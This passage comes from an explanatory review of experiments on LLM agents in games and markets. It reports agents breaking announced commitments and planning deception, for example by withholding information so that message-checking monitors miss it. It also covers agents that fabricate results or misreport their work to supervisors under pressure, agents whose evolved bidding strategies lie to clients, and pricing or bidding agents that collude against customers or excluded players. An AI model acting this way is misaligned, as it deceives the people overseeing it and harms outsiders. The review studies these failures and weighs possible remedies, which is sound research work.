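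Claude earned more because Llama's agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, which pays 0. Claude went, usually found the bar nearly empty and earned 10. The gap in earnings is far larger than in the diner's dilemma, but it didn't come from exploitation. Claude took nothing from the Llama agents, and one of them could have joined it and earned 10 as well.

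### Honest about defecting

In groups that combined Claude and GPT-5.2, neither model earned more than the other in the diner's dilemma, because all the agents ordered the expensive dish in virtually every round. In the first round, both models announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, Shi and colleagues report, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. The agents became honest but did not cooperate more, and their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

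Agents seem to become truthful by the fourth round mainly in groups with one GPT-5.2 agent and four Claude agents, where each model broke between 10% and 28% of its commitments over the whole game. If all agents are truthful from the fourth round on, they can break at most 30% of their commitments overall. With one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, the GPT-5.2 agents broke 66% or 76% of their commitments, depending on whether Claude announced first or last, so most of them can't have become truthful that early.

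Agents placed more trust in those that kept their word. When the lone GPT-5.2 agent announced first, the Claude agents' average trust in it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five, although it never stopped defecting. The wording of the trust scale encourages this, since a score of 5 means that an agent "reliably follows through", which is true of an agent that always announces the expensive dish and then orders it.

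Shi found the same pattern in an agent that was losing money. Llama's trust in Claude rose from 2.08 to 3.27 while Claude earned far more than Llama. By then, Claude was announcing its expensive orders truthfully. An operator that judged groups by how much their agents trusted one another would rate this group as improving and Llama's nearly perfect cooperation with its own copies as a failure.

### Promises that somebody else made

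Games that agents play only once provide a baseline for judging what repetition adds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same six one-shot games. The experimenters wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination, so all models faced identical temptations. The models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

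The study sorted these breaks by whom they helped, assuming that everyone else kept their word. If two players have promised to volunteer, one of them can withdraw and gain 1 at nobody's expense. In the diner's dilemma, any profitable break hurts the group. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when doing so could help them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when it could help them only at the group's expense. Models therefore seem more reluctant to break promises that others depend on, although the two kinds of opportunity come from different games.

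The average rate was lower in the repeated games, at 49%, but repetition may not be the reason, because that study used three other models and its agents chose their own announcements. The fall from 70% to 44% within those games is better evidence that repetition makes agents keep their word, since the models and rules stayed the same throughout.

The two studies also give different impressions of how deliberately agents break their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for how far the agent acknowledged what it was doing. For most models, most of this reasoning either ignored the promise or mentioned it without recognising that the agent was breaking it. In the repeated games, agents had already planned to break most of the commitments they broke.

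Shi attributes the difference to the set-up. An agent that has to write its own announcement must think about how the announcement relates to its action, and a planning stage gives it a place to write down that reasoning. By contrast, an agent given a ready-made promise can choose the most profitable action without thinking about the promise.

### When agents can simply stay silent

Outside these experiments, agents rarely have to announce anything. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the compulsory announcement and the payoff table. Four GPT-5.4 agents searched the regions around a shared settlement for the food and water it needed. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region and could message the others. Each agent's goal was stated in one sentence, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Across 150 games, all, some or none of the agents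 had goals that matched the group's survival.

Without announcements, the researchers could not count broken commitments. Instead, they compared each message with what the sender had observed, and each private plan with what the agent then did. The table gives results for groups whose members all had the same kind of goal.

| | All cooperative | All competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Messages classed as deceptive | 28.65% | 21.65% |
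| Decisions with planned deception | 4.75% | 24.65% |
| Decisions with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 6.15% |

Competitive agents sent fewer deceptive messages but planned deception about five times as often. They often carried it out by withholding information. Depending on the kind of group, agents sent no deceptive message in 61% to 93% of the turns in which they planned deception. In the repeated games, agents had to announce something, so an agent that wanted to mislead the others had to lie. When messages were optional, an agent could keep a food source to itself by not mentioning it. A monitor that checks messages for lies would miss most of this planned deception.

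The high figure for cooperative agents is harder to interpret, because they had no obvious reason to mislead partners who shared their goal and most of their deception was unplanned. Made-up claims became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran short of supplies. Shi describes this as deception under pressure, but a false claim about food can also be a guess or a mistake. The results come from one model at low reasoning effort, so the contrast between cooperative and competitive agents may not hold for other models.

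### Does a written plan show intent?

Shi and colleagues use the term "self-reported premeditation" when an agent plans to announce one thing and do another, then carries out the plan. They call it self-reported because the plan is text the model generates and may not reflect the process that produced its action, so it may be weaker evidence of intent than it appears. They also ask readers not to treat their rates as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

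The design gives further reasons for caution. The prompts for the announcement and the final action both included the agent's own plan. An agent whose action matches its plan may simply be staying consistent with its prompt, so the match is not independent evidence that the plan caused the action. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues do not report a version without the planning stage, which would show whether agents lie as often when nobody asks them for a plan.

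An agent can plan to say something false without planning to exploit anyone. Llama's premeditation rate in the diner's dilemma was 99.8%, but it planned to announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one, which benefited the whole group. Conversely, an agent that breaks a promise without mentioning it may still have represented the promise internally, and the written reasoning in the one-shot games can't rule this out.

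Plans may be useful to an operator whatever they show about intent, because they come before the action. Across the 18 uniform conditions, raising an alarm whenever an agent's plan differed from the announcement that followed would have caught 79% of broken commitments before they happened, and 90% of the alarms would have been correct. In the volunteer's dilemma with GPT-5.2, however, this method would have caught fewer than one in twenty broken commitments, and only about 7% of the alarms would have been correct. Agents there usually decided after hearing the others, so their plans were a poor guide to what they would do.

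## What incentives make agents less honest over time?

In the ten-round games of the previous section, agents on average broke fewer promises over time. Other researchers have tested whether agents become less honest when they are given permission to lie, rewarded for winning customers, or interrupted in their work by urgent demands. Most of these changes made agents less truthful, though by very different amounts.

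### Permission to lie

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, built a game of war and pollution in which 20 agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, play for up to 40 turns. Each agent owns factories and an army and can attack its neighbours on a network. An attacker with the larger army captures some of its victim's factories. Polluting factories and armies use up a shared natural stock, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt included a false claim that agents could restore this stock.

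In most versions, agents announce each turn whom, if anyone, they will attack in the next turn. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44% of announcements were false when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when it permitted lying. The table shows the three types of false announcement.

| Type | Announcement | Action in the next turn | Effect of permission |
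|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Will attack X | Attacks nobody | Modest rise |
| Diversion | Will attack X | Attacks Y | Rises from 17% to 34% of announcements |
| Backstab | Will attack nobody | Attacks somebody | Little change, at 2% or less |

Diversion accounts for 17 of the 21 percentage points that permission added. Agents almost never promised peace and then attacked, whatever the prompt said.

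The 44% figure probably overstates deliberate lying. Agents see their neighbours' current armies each turn, so an agent may call off an attack because its target has rearmed. Bhandary and colleagues did not ask the agents for their private plans, so they cannot tell a bluff from a change of mind. The doubling of diversion is better evidence of intent, because the two versions differed only in what the prompt said about lying.

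In some games, agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been so far. This record made backstabbing rarer but left the overall share of false announcements about the same. It also helped groups preserve the natural stock. When agents did not have permission to lie, 54% of the stock remained at the end with the record and 40% without it. When they had permission, the figures were 61% and 46%. Knowing who had lied may have helped agents deal with liars.

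Telling agents how much of the natural stock was left had a similar effect on their announcements. According to the paper's introduction, this information reduced lying, but in the detailed results agents lied 65% to 70% of the time with or without it. Agents who had the information bluffed more and diverted less than those who didn't.

### Rewriting a strategy to win

Agents that adapt can learn to be dishonest without anyone permitting it. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, but the client sees only what the bidders claim.

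The bidders improve through a loop with three steps:

1. The agent bids through a session of five rounds and sees its rival's statements and the results.
2. It reads the record of the session and writes down why it won or lost.
3. It rewrites its own instructions in light of that analysis, then bids again.

The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, and each agent went through the loop only once. GPT-4o played the client, and another copy compared the bidders' statements with their true costs and abilities. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention deception.

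| Model | Contests won, before and after | Contests with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |

All six models already deceived the client in most contests before they had revised anything. The loop then raised the share of turns with a false claim by 12 to 20 percentage points.

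The size of these changes is doubtful because the "before" figures are inconsistent. They match the figures for contests in which each bidder makes a single statement. The last two columns should be equal for such contests, but they are far apart. Each bidder also won at most 12% of those contests, although the client had instructions to name one of the two as the winner.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can do better against it. Having one bidder revise its strategy once does not test this. The experiment also does not show clearly whether honesty could win. For 10 of the scenarios, the researchers told Gemini, Qwen and Kimi to revise their strategies honestly and win "by being the best option". Gemini then won every contest, but the agents given this instruction still made false claims in about 40% of their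 turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 for agents revising without guidance. The researchers interpret the higher number as the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, but the measure counts only falsehoods. The agents' prompts also still permitted deception, which contradicted the new advice.

Ying and colleagues then moved strategies developed in one scenario to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with strategies that the researchers had encouraged to be deceptive. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy carried over less well, winning 67% of contests, but that was still well above the 11% to 22% won by agents that had not revised their strategies.

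The contest's design made honesty unlikely to succeed. The contest ended when the client chose a winner, before the client could discover that a website promised in 14 days would take 21. Agents therefore could not be caught lying, although the advice to be honest warned them that "being caught will ruin your reputation".

### Training on what an audience likes

A company can also adapt an agent by training it on customers' reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of them chose. In a second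 method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The prompts told the models to stay truthful. After training, El and Zou compared each model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

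| Setting | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% | −29% |

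The paper's abstract makes the results look more dramatic, partly because it pairs some gains in success with rises in falsehood from a different model or training method. The percentage increases also start from small numbers. Qwen's 40% rise in false sales pitches is an increase from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. Its false social media posts rose much more, from about 17 to 49. In one example, the news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

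Llama became both more truthful and more popular on social media, so competition for an audience does not always reward falsehood. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. They tried replacing the simulated people's biographies with facts such as age, education and income. On average, false claims still rose by 18% in sales and did not change in elections. On social media, false claims rose by 9%.

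Human participants, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But both groups judged the pitches without using the product. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might do less harm, because real users can draw on other knowledge and penalise invented claims.

### Pressure in a long job

An agent working for a supervisor has a different reason to deceive, which is to hide that a task has gone wrong. *LH-Deception*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), simulates a consulting job of 14 tasks, in which later tasks build on earlier results. One agent does the work. A supervisor, played by GPT-5 mini, reviews each attempt and can ask for up to two more. After the job, an auditor, played by GPT-5, reads the whole record and marks each attempt as deceptive or not.

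About half the tasks included an unexpected event at one of four levels of pressure. For example, part of a survey might be missing at low pressure, while all the survey results might be lost at critical pressure, which makes it more tempting to invent them. In the main experiment, the auditor marked from 21% of attempts as deceptive for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of pressure on two models.

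| Pressure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 21% |
| Medium | 58% | 36% |
| High | 65% | 38% |
| Critical | 51% | 48% |

The rise for DeepSeek V3.1 is large compared with its margin of error. GPT-4o's rise from low to high pressure is about as large as its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often responded to critical events by stressing the need for reliable work, which may explain the drop in the last row.

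The supervisor rated its trust in the worker on a scale from −1 to 1, starting at 0. Across the 11 models, those that deceived more generally earned less trust. Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived in 25% of attempts and averaged 0.46, while DeepSeek V3 averaged −0.90. This pattern is partly built in, because the prompt defined trust as confidence in the worker's honesty and told the supervisor how to react to deception. OpenAI's o3 was an exception. It deceived in 41% of attempts but earned more trust (0.30) than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.09), which deceived half as often. The supervisor may have missed much of o3's deception.

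Models that needed more attempts to finish the job deceived more often, with a correlation of 0.72. Xu and colleagues suggest that less capable models struggle to satisfy the supervisor and resort to deception. Deception could also cause the extra attempts, since the supervisor was instructed to send back seriously deceptive work.

Some deception was visible only over several rounds. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its sources in a particular way. Gemini kept getting the citations wrong and then claimed to have "internalized" the rule. An auditor that saw the full history marked 64% of GPT-4o's attempts as deceptive, while one that saw only the step after each event marked 51%.

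These rates depend on what the auditor counts as deceptive. It looked for a plausible intent to mislead but could not read the worker's private reasoning. Its verdicts on 155 attempts agreed fairly well with those of three human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A human reviewer who separately checked one job disagreed with one of 16 verdicts, in which the auditor had treated a newly proposed threshold as an invented fact.

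### When would honesty pay?

Suppose an agent sells one item a week on an online marketplace. It earns 10 if it describes the item honestly and 5 more if it exaggerates. The marketplace detects an exaggeration with probability p and fines the seller F. Exaggerating then adds 5 − p × F to expected earnings, so honesty pays if

p × F ≥ 5

A fine slightly larger than the gain is therefore enough only if the marketplace detects nearly every exaggeration. If it detects one in five, the fine has to be at least 25, and if it detects one in twenty, at least 100.

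False alarms raise the fine needed further, because they also punish honest sellers. Suppose the marketplace fines 20% of exaggerations but also 10% of honest descriptions. Exaggerating then raises the chance of a fine by only 10 percentage points, so the fine must be at least 50.

A reputation can replace the fine if it follows the agent. Suppose buyers learn of every detected exaggeration and never buy from that agent again. With δ as the chance of another week, the agent can compare two expected totals:

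- Always honest: 10/(1 − δ)
- Always exaggerate: 15/(1 − δ(1 − p))

With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.2, honesty earns 100 and exaggeration about 54. Honesty remains the better choice as long as p is at least 0.5 × (1 − δ)/δ, so a long relationship can make up for weak detection. The minimum p is about 6% when δ is 0.9, but if δ is only 0.5, the marketplace has to detect at least half of all exaggerations.

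This deterrent disappears if a banned agent can return the next week under a new name and find buyers straight away. One solution is to charge for new names. Exaggerating then earns the agent 5 now but costs it an average of 0.9 × 0.2 times the charge, so the charge must be at least 28, or nearly three weeks of honest earnings, to deter it.

None of the experiments above fully met these conditions. The clients in the bidding contests and the audiences in El and Zou's training never learned which claims were false, so p was effectively zero and no penalty could have deterred a lie. In the war game, every false announcement became known a turn later, but the rules set no penalty for it, so only the neighbours' reactions could punish it. The supervisor in the consulting job could send work back but could not replace the worker.

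The closest thing to a tested remedy in these experiments is the war game's record of past truthfulness, which reduced only the rarest kind of lie. Gossip was more effective at encouraging generosity in the donor game, where agents with a bad reputation lost the help of others. This difference suggests that a record must affect what an agent earns to be effective, though the two games differ in many other ways.

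*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that most research on dishonest marketplace agents either documents the problem or tries to change the model, and leaves out the incentives that a marketplace's operator controls. It therefore studies how to design reputation penalties when the operator does not know which claims are true. The operator would need other evidence, such as complaints or returned goods, and the quality of that evidence would determine both p and the rate of false alarms.

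Model providers can also limit what customers train the models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Falsehoods that earn nothing

Agents sometimes lie for reasons other than gain, which penalties of this kind do not account for. In the one-shot games that Shi and colleagues studied, for example, an agent could not profit from breaking some of its promises if the other players kept theirs.

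Some of the falsehoods in this section also seem to have brought little or no reward. When El and Zou trained Qwen on sales pitches without text feedback, false claims rose by 57%, but its win rate against the untrained version was only 50.1%. After training with text feedback, Llama's pitches won 55.9% of comparisons, but only 2.6% of the pitches contained false claims. Even if those claims had turned a certain loss into a win every time, they would account for less than half of the gain over 50%. Most of Llama's improvement must have come from other changes, such as a livelier style, and the extra falsehoods may have been a by-product.

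Bhandary and colleagues did not report whether agents that lied more in the war game did better than their neighbours. Survival rates were higher when the prompt permitted lying (40% against 26% without the truthfulness record, and 47% against 32% with it), but these are averages for whole groups. In the consulting job, DeepSeek V3.1 deceived in 21% of attempts even at low pressure. Xu and colleagues argue that the wish to satisfy the supervisor is itself an incentive, so an agent may have a reason to lie even in a job without unexpected events.

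The distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. A penalty can deter an agent that weighs the gain from a lie against the risk, but several models in earlier sections responded weakly to stated odds and payoffs. A penalty can still work through selection if the operator keeps or trains on the agents that earn most, because it lowers the earnings of frequent liars. If an agent reports the wrong figure because it misread a file, checking its work against the file will do more good than a larger fine.

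## When does cooperation between agents harm outsiders?

In the fishing and public-goods games, everyone affected by the outcome was also a player, so more cooperation usually left everyone better off. Two sellers that keep their prices high are also cooperating, since each gives up the quick profit from undercutting the other. But their customers pay more, and the sellers' payoffs don't include that loss. When learning programs arrive at such prices without being designed to, researchers call it algorithmic collusion.

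### Two sellers and their customers

Most of the pricing experiments below use the same simple market. Two sellers each pay 1 to make a unit and set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same time. Seller 1 then sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them, because the products differ a little. The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. The table shows the profits from this formula at three pairs of prices.

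| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both keep prices high | 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.93 | 41.17 | 19.99 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.93, but A can then raise its own profit for one round from 33.75 to 41.17 by cutting its price to 1.66. If B responds by charging 1.47 from then on, A earns 22.29 a round. A does at least as well by keeping its price at 1.93 if the chance of another round is at least (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29), or about 0.39. The delivery firms needed a chance of 0.5, so cooperation is easier to sustain here.

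When both sellers raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.93, together they gain about 23 a round. The buyers lose about 39 in surplus, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. The remaining 16 is lost because some people stop buying a product they value at more than it costs to make. A researcher who measured only the sellers would record full cooperation, the highest joint payoff and a Gini coefficient of 0.

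### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Independent learners often drift towards defection, as the section on adaptation explained. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that they can also learn to cooperate. Their sellers used Q-learning, the method of estimating long-run values that Leibo and colleagues combined with neural networks in the apple-gathering game. Here the situation includes recent prices, so a seller can learn to respond differently to a rival that kept its price up than to one that cut it.

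Suppose a seller estimates that charging 1.93 in the current situation has a value of 600. It charges that price, earns 33.75, and estimates that its best option in the new situation has a value of 650. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller calculates a target of 33.75 + 0.95 × 650 = 651.25 from this round. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves its original estimate a tenth of the way to that target, from 600 to about 605.

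The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they could communicate only through prices. They could have kept prices high because they had failed to discover that undercutting pays, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether they had learned to cooperate by forcing one seller to cut its price. Its rival punished the cut for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

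A common objection is that such learning takes too long to matter in a real market. A seller that chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' prices from the last round has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values to learn. It updates only one per round, while its rival's behaviour is also changing. Competitors can also exploit these learners easily. The outcome also depends on the algorithm's setup. Asker and colleagues (2023) found that prices changed substantially when Q-learning sellers could use the fact that lower prices sell more.

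Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed and when the market was uncertain. These results answer the doubt that the market was too simple, but not the doubt about learning time. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, though it would have to guess how its rivals will behave. Another kind of seller needs no such training, and so provides a more important answer to the doubt about learning time.

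### Sellers built on language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used GPT-4 agents as both sellers. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, profits and notes, then set a price. It did not know the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program. Its instructions did not suggest retaliating or avoiding price wars.

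Both versions of the prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore many strategies. They differed in a few lines at the end:

- The profit prompt repeated the goal and added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

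In 21 runs with each prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt, almost halfway from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and total profit came close to the maximum.

The extra lines in the undercutting prompt seem to have changed what the agents focused on. They did not teach the agents anything new, since agents with the profit prompt already answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more.

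Another version of the undercutting prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Prices hardly moved, averaging 1.685. Fish and colleagues had thought this prompt might lower prices, because impatient sellers should in theory find it harder to keep them high. But the prompt didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profits. In this market, high prices can last as long as sellers value profit in the next round at least 0.39 times as much as profit in the present one, so a mild preference for earlier profits need not change anything.

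### What the sellers' notes reveal

The agents often gave reasons for their plans in their notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of the 221.

To test whether agents' notes affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price 0.039 higher on average than it originally had, which is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but since prices moved in opposite directions, the content of the new sentence must have mattered.

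The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the associated cut was about 0.002. If this pattern held for large cuts, a seller that dropped its price from 1.93 to 1.66 would see the other cut its price by less than 0.03, which would hardly deter it. These estimates come from ordinary play, not from forced cuts like those in the Q-learning study, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

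A seller can also profit by undercutting a rival that keeps its prices high. When Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than the other. An owner who copied the better earner in such a pair would choose the undercutting prompt, which in this case would help customers.

### Newer models and other kinds of market

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt test with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two years after the original experiment. The median price over 21 runs was 1.72, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. GPT-4 had come closer to the maximum profit. In separate work, they found that Claude and Gemini models also priced above the competitive level, to varying degrees.

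*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the joint-profit price in only one run in 21. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Whether language models overcharge therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt, although the profit prompt led to higher prices in both studies.

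Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied firms that choose how much of several products to supply, where a larger total supply lowers the price. The language-model agents divided the products between them, which leaves each firm with less competition.

None of these sellers needed an explicit agreement. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had ways to communicate and used them to collude. Results from markets where agents can't communicate may therefore understate the risk in markets where they can.

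### Bidders who lower their bids together

Bidders in an auction face the same temptation as sellers, but they gain from low prices and the auctioneer loses. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth v to each of them. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single auction, we would expect each agent to bid v and earn nothing, because the other could profit by slightly outbidding any lower bid.

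When the agents were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below v and earned an average of 0.115v each. If both always bid nothing, each would win half the time and average 0.5v, so they achieved a little under a quarter of the possible gain. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they bid close to v and earned 0.006v.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied Gemini Pro agents bidding for shares of a resource, such as network capacity. Each agent always pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. In one version, two agents each value the whole resource at 2.

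| Each agent's bid | Each agent's share | Each agent's payoff | Operator's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equilibrium of a single round) | Half | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Half | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.2 |

Over ten rounds, the agents reduced their bids together and came close to the best joint outcome for themselves. Yao and colleagues call that outcome the social welfare solution, but their measure of welfare counts only the bidders. In this example the total value of the resource is 2 whatever the agents bid, so everything they gain comes from the operator.

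This plan came from the prompt, which explained that lowering bids together would benefit everyone bidding, and told the agent to signal with a low bid, match a low bid and punish a high one. When told to consider only the current round, agents bid at the equilibrium level. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds, without the hint, changed their bids very slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. The experiment shows that language models can carry out such a plan when given one, which is a weaker result than the one for price-setting.

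### When some players collude against the rest

The outsiders may also be players in the same game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in groups of four a secret way to work with one other player against the remaining two. They tested two versions of this in a bluffing card game and in Cleanup, the game of apples and river waste from the section on adaptation. The table shows payoff equality with and without such an alliance.

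| Game | No collusion | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing card game | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

If two of four players split all the rewards evenly and the other two got nothing, equality would be 0.5. The lowest figure in the table is not far from that, even though the scores include games played before the alliance began. In Cleanup, the excluded players almost stopped earning, while the pair continued to collect rewards.

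These games used only four small open models, with three runs per condition, so the size of the effect may be very different for stronger models. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, because the advantage was meant to help the pair at the others' expense. Anyone who measured only how well the pair worked together would see excellent cooperation.

### Can an agent cooperate but refuse to collude?

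Vallinder and Hughes, whose donor game rewarded generous societies of Claude agents, end their paper by asking how to build agents that can develop cooperation where it benefits society but refuse to collude against people's laws or interests. This is difficult because both kinds of cooperation can have the same payoff table. An agent that values the future, forgives small lapses and expects retaliation will cooperate well in managing a shared lake, but it will also help to keep prices high. To tell the two situations apart, it has to consider people outside the game.

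The simplest proposal for preventing collusion is to tell the agent not to collude, or to rely on its training to refuse. GPT-4 in ChatGPT answered that it would not lead a merchant into collusion, but GPT-4 sellers kept prices high when they had the chance. Zeng and Rudzicz tested refusal more directly and found that 10 of 12 models accepted at least 98% of offers to collude, even though the offers described the advantage as unfair to others.

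The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused the secret advantage. Qwen accepted help that was open to every player on equal terms, so it could apparently tell fair help from an unfair advantage, while Claude refused this help too. But both models' refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When a neutral description left out both the unfairness and the adversarial language, they accepted the secret advantage in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on its form. Removing only the statement that it was unfair had less effect. Claude still refused both forms, and Qwen accepted one form in 86% of cases but never the other.

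Another approach is to change the market instead of the agent. Garra compared three remedies in the two-seller game, with seven runs for each prompt.

| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price | Runs above competitive price, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
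| Damages for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The damages worked even though the agents didn't know the rule and saw only that their profits were lower when they overcharged for long periods. Adding a third seller lowered prices most, but a regulator can't easily create a new competitor, and prices below the competitive level may drive sellers out of the market. With so few runs and only one model, the order of the two middle rows could be due to chance.

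Damages have an advantage over a fixed fine because they grow with the overcharge. In the two-seller market, a price of 1.93 overcharges buyers by 0.45 on each of about 36 units, or 16.5 per seller a round, and brings each seller 11.5 more profit. Suppose a court detects the overcharge with probability p and orders the seller to pay k times the amount. Charging 1.93 is then less profitable than competing if p × k is above about 0.7. Sellers could still gain from a smaller overcharge unless p × k is at least about 0.9. If damages are triple the overcharge, reaching 0.9 requires the court to detect about 30% of cases. A fixed fine that is too small to stop collusion gives sellers no reason to choose a smaller overcharge. Garra cites a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone similarly do not change the price that a cartel eventually settles on.

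Such a rule is harder to apply outside a simulation. Garra's software had the exact competitive price, but a regulator would have to estimate it from costs and demand. If the estimate is too low, the rule punishes honest sellers.

Another option is to limit what agents can see. Yao and colleagues report that larger groups of bidders did not reach the low-bid outcome when they saw only the total of all bids, not individual bids. This fits the theory, since an agent cannot punish a defector it cannot identify. But hiding this information would also weaken cooperation among agents sharing a lake, so a designer would have to decide in each case what each agent should see.

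The law can also hold the owners responsible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But several merchants could each instruct an agent innocently, without agreeing with each other or knowing what their agents had learned. A merchant can reduce this risk by testing an agent against copies of itself and comparing its prices with the competitive level. Testing whether it refuses an offer to collude would not be enough, because the sellers in these experiments kept prices high without receiving one.

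## How do AI agents change the way people cooperate?

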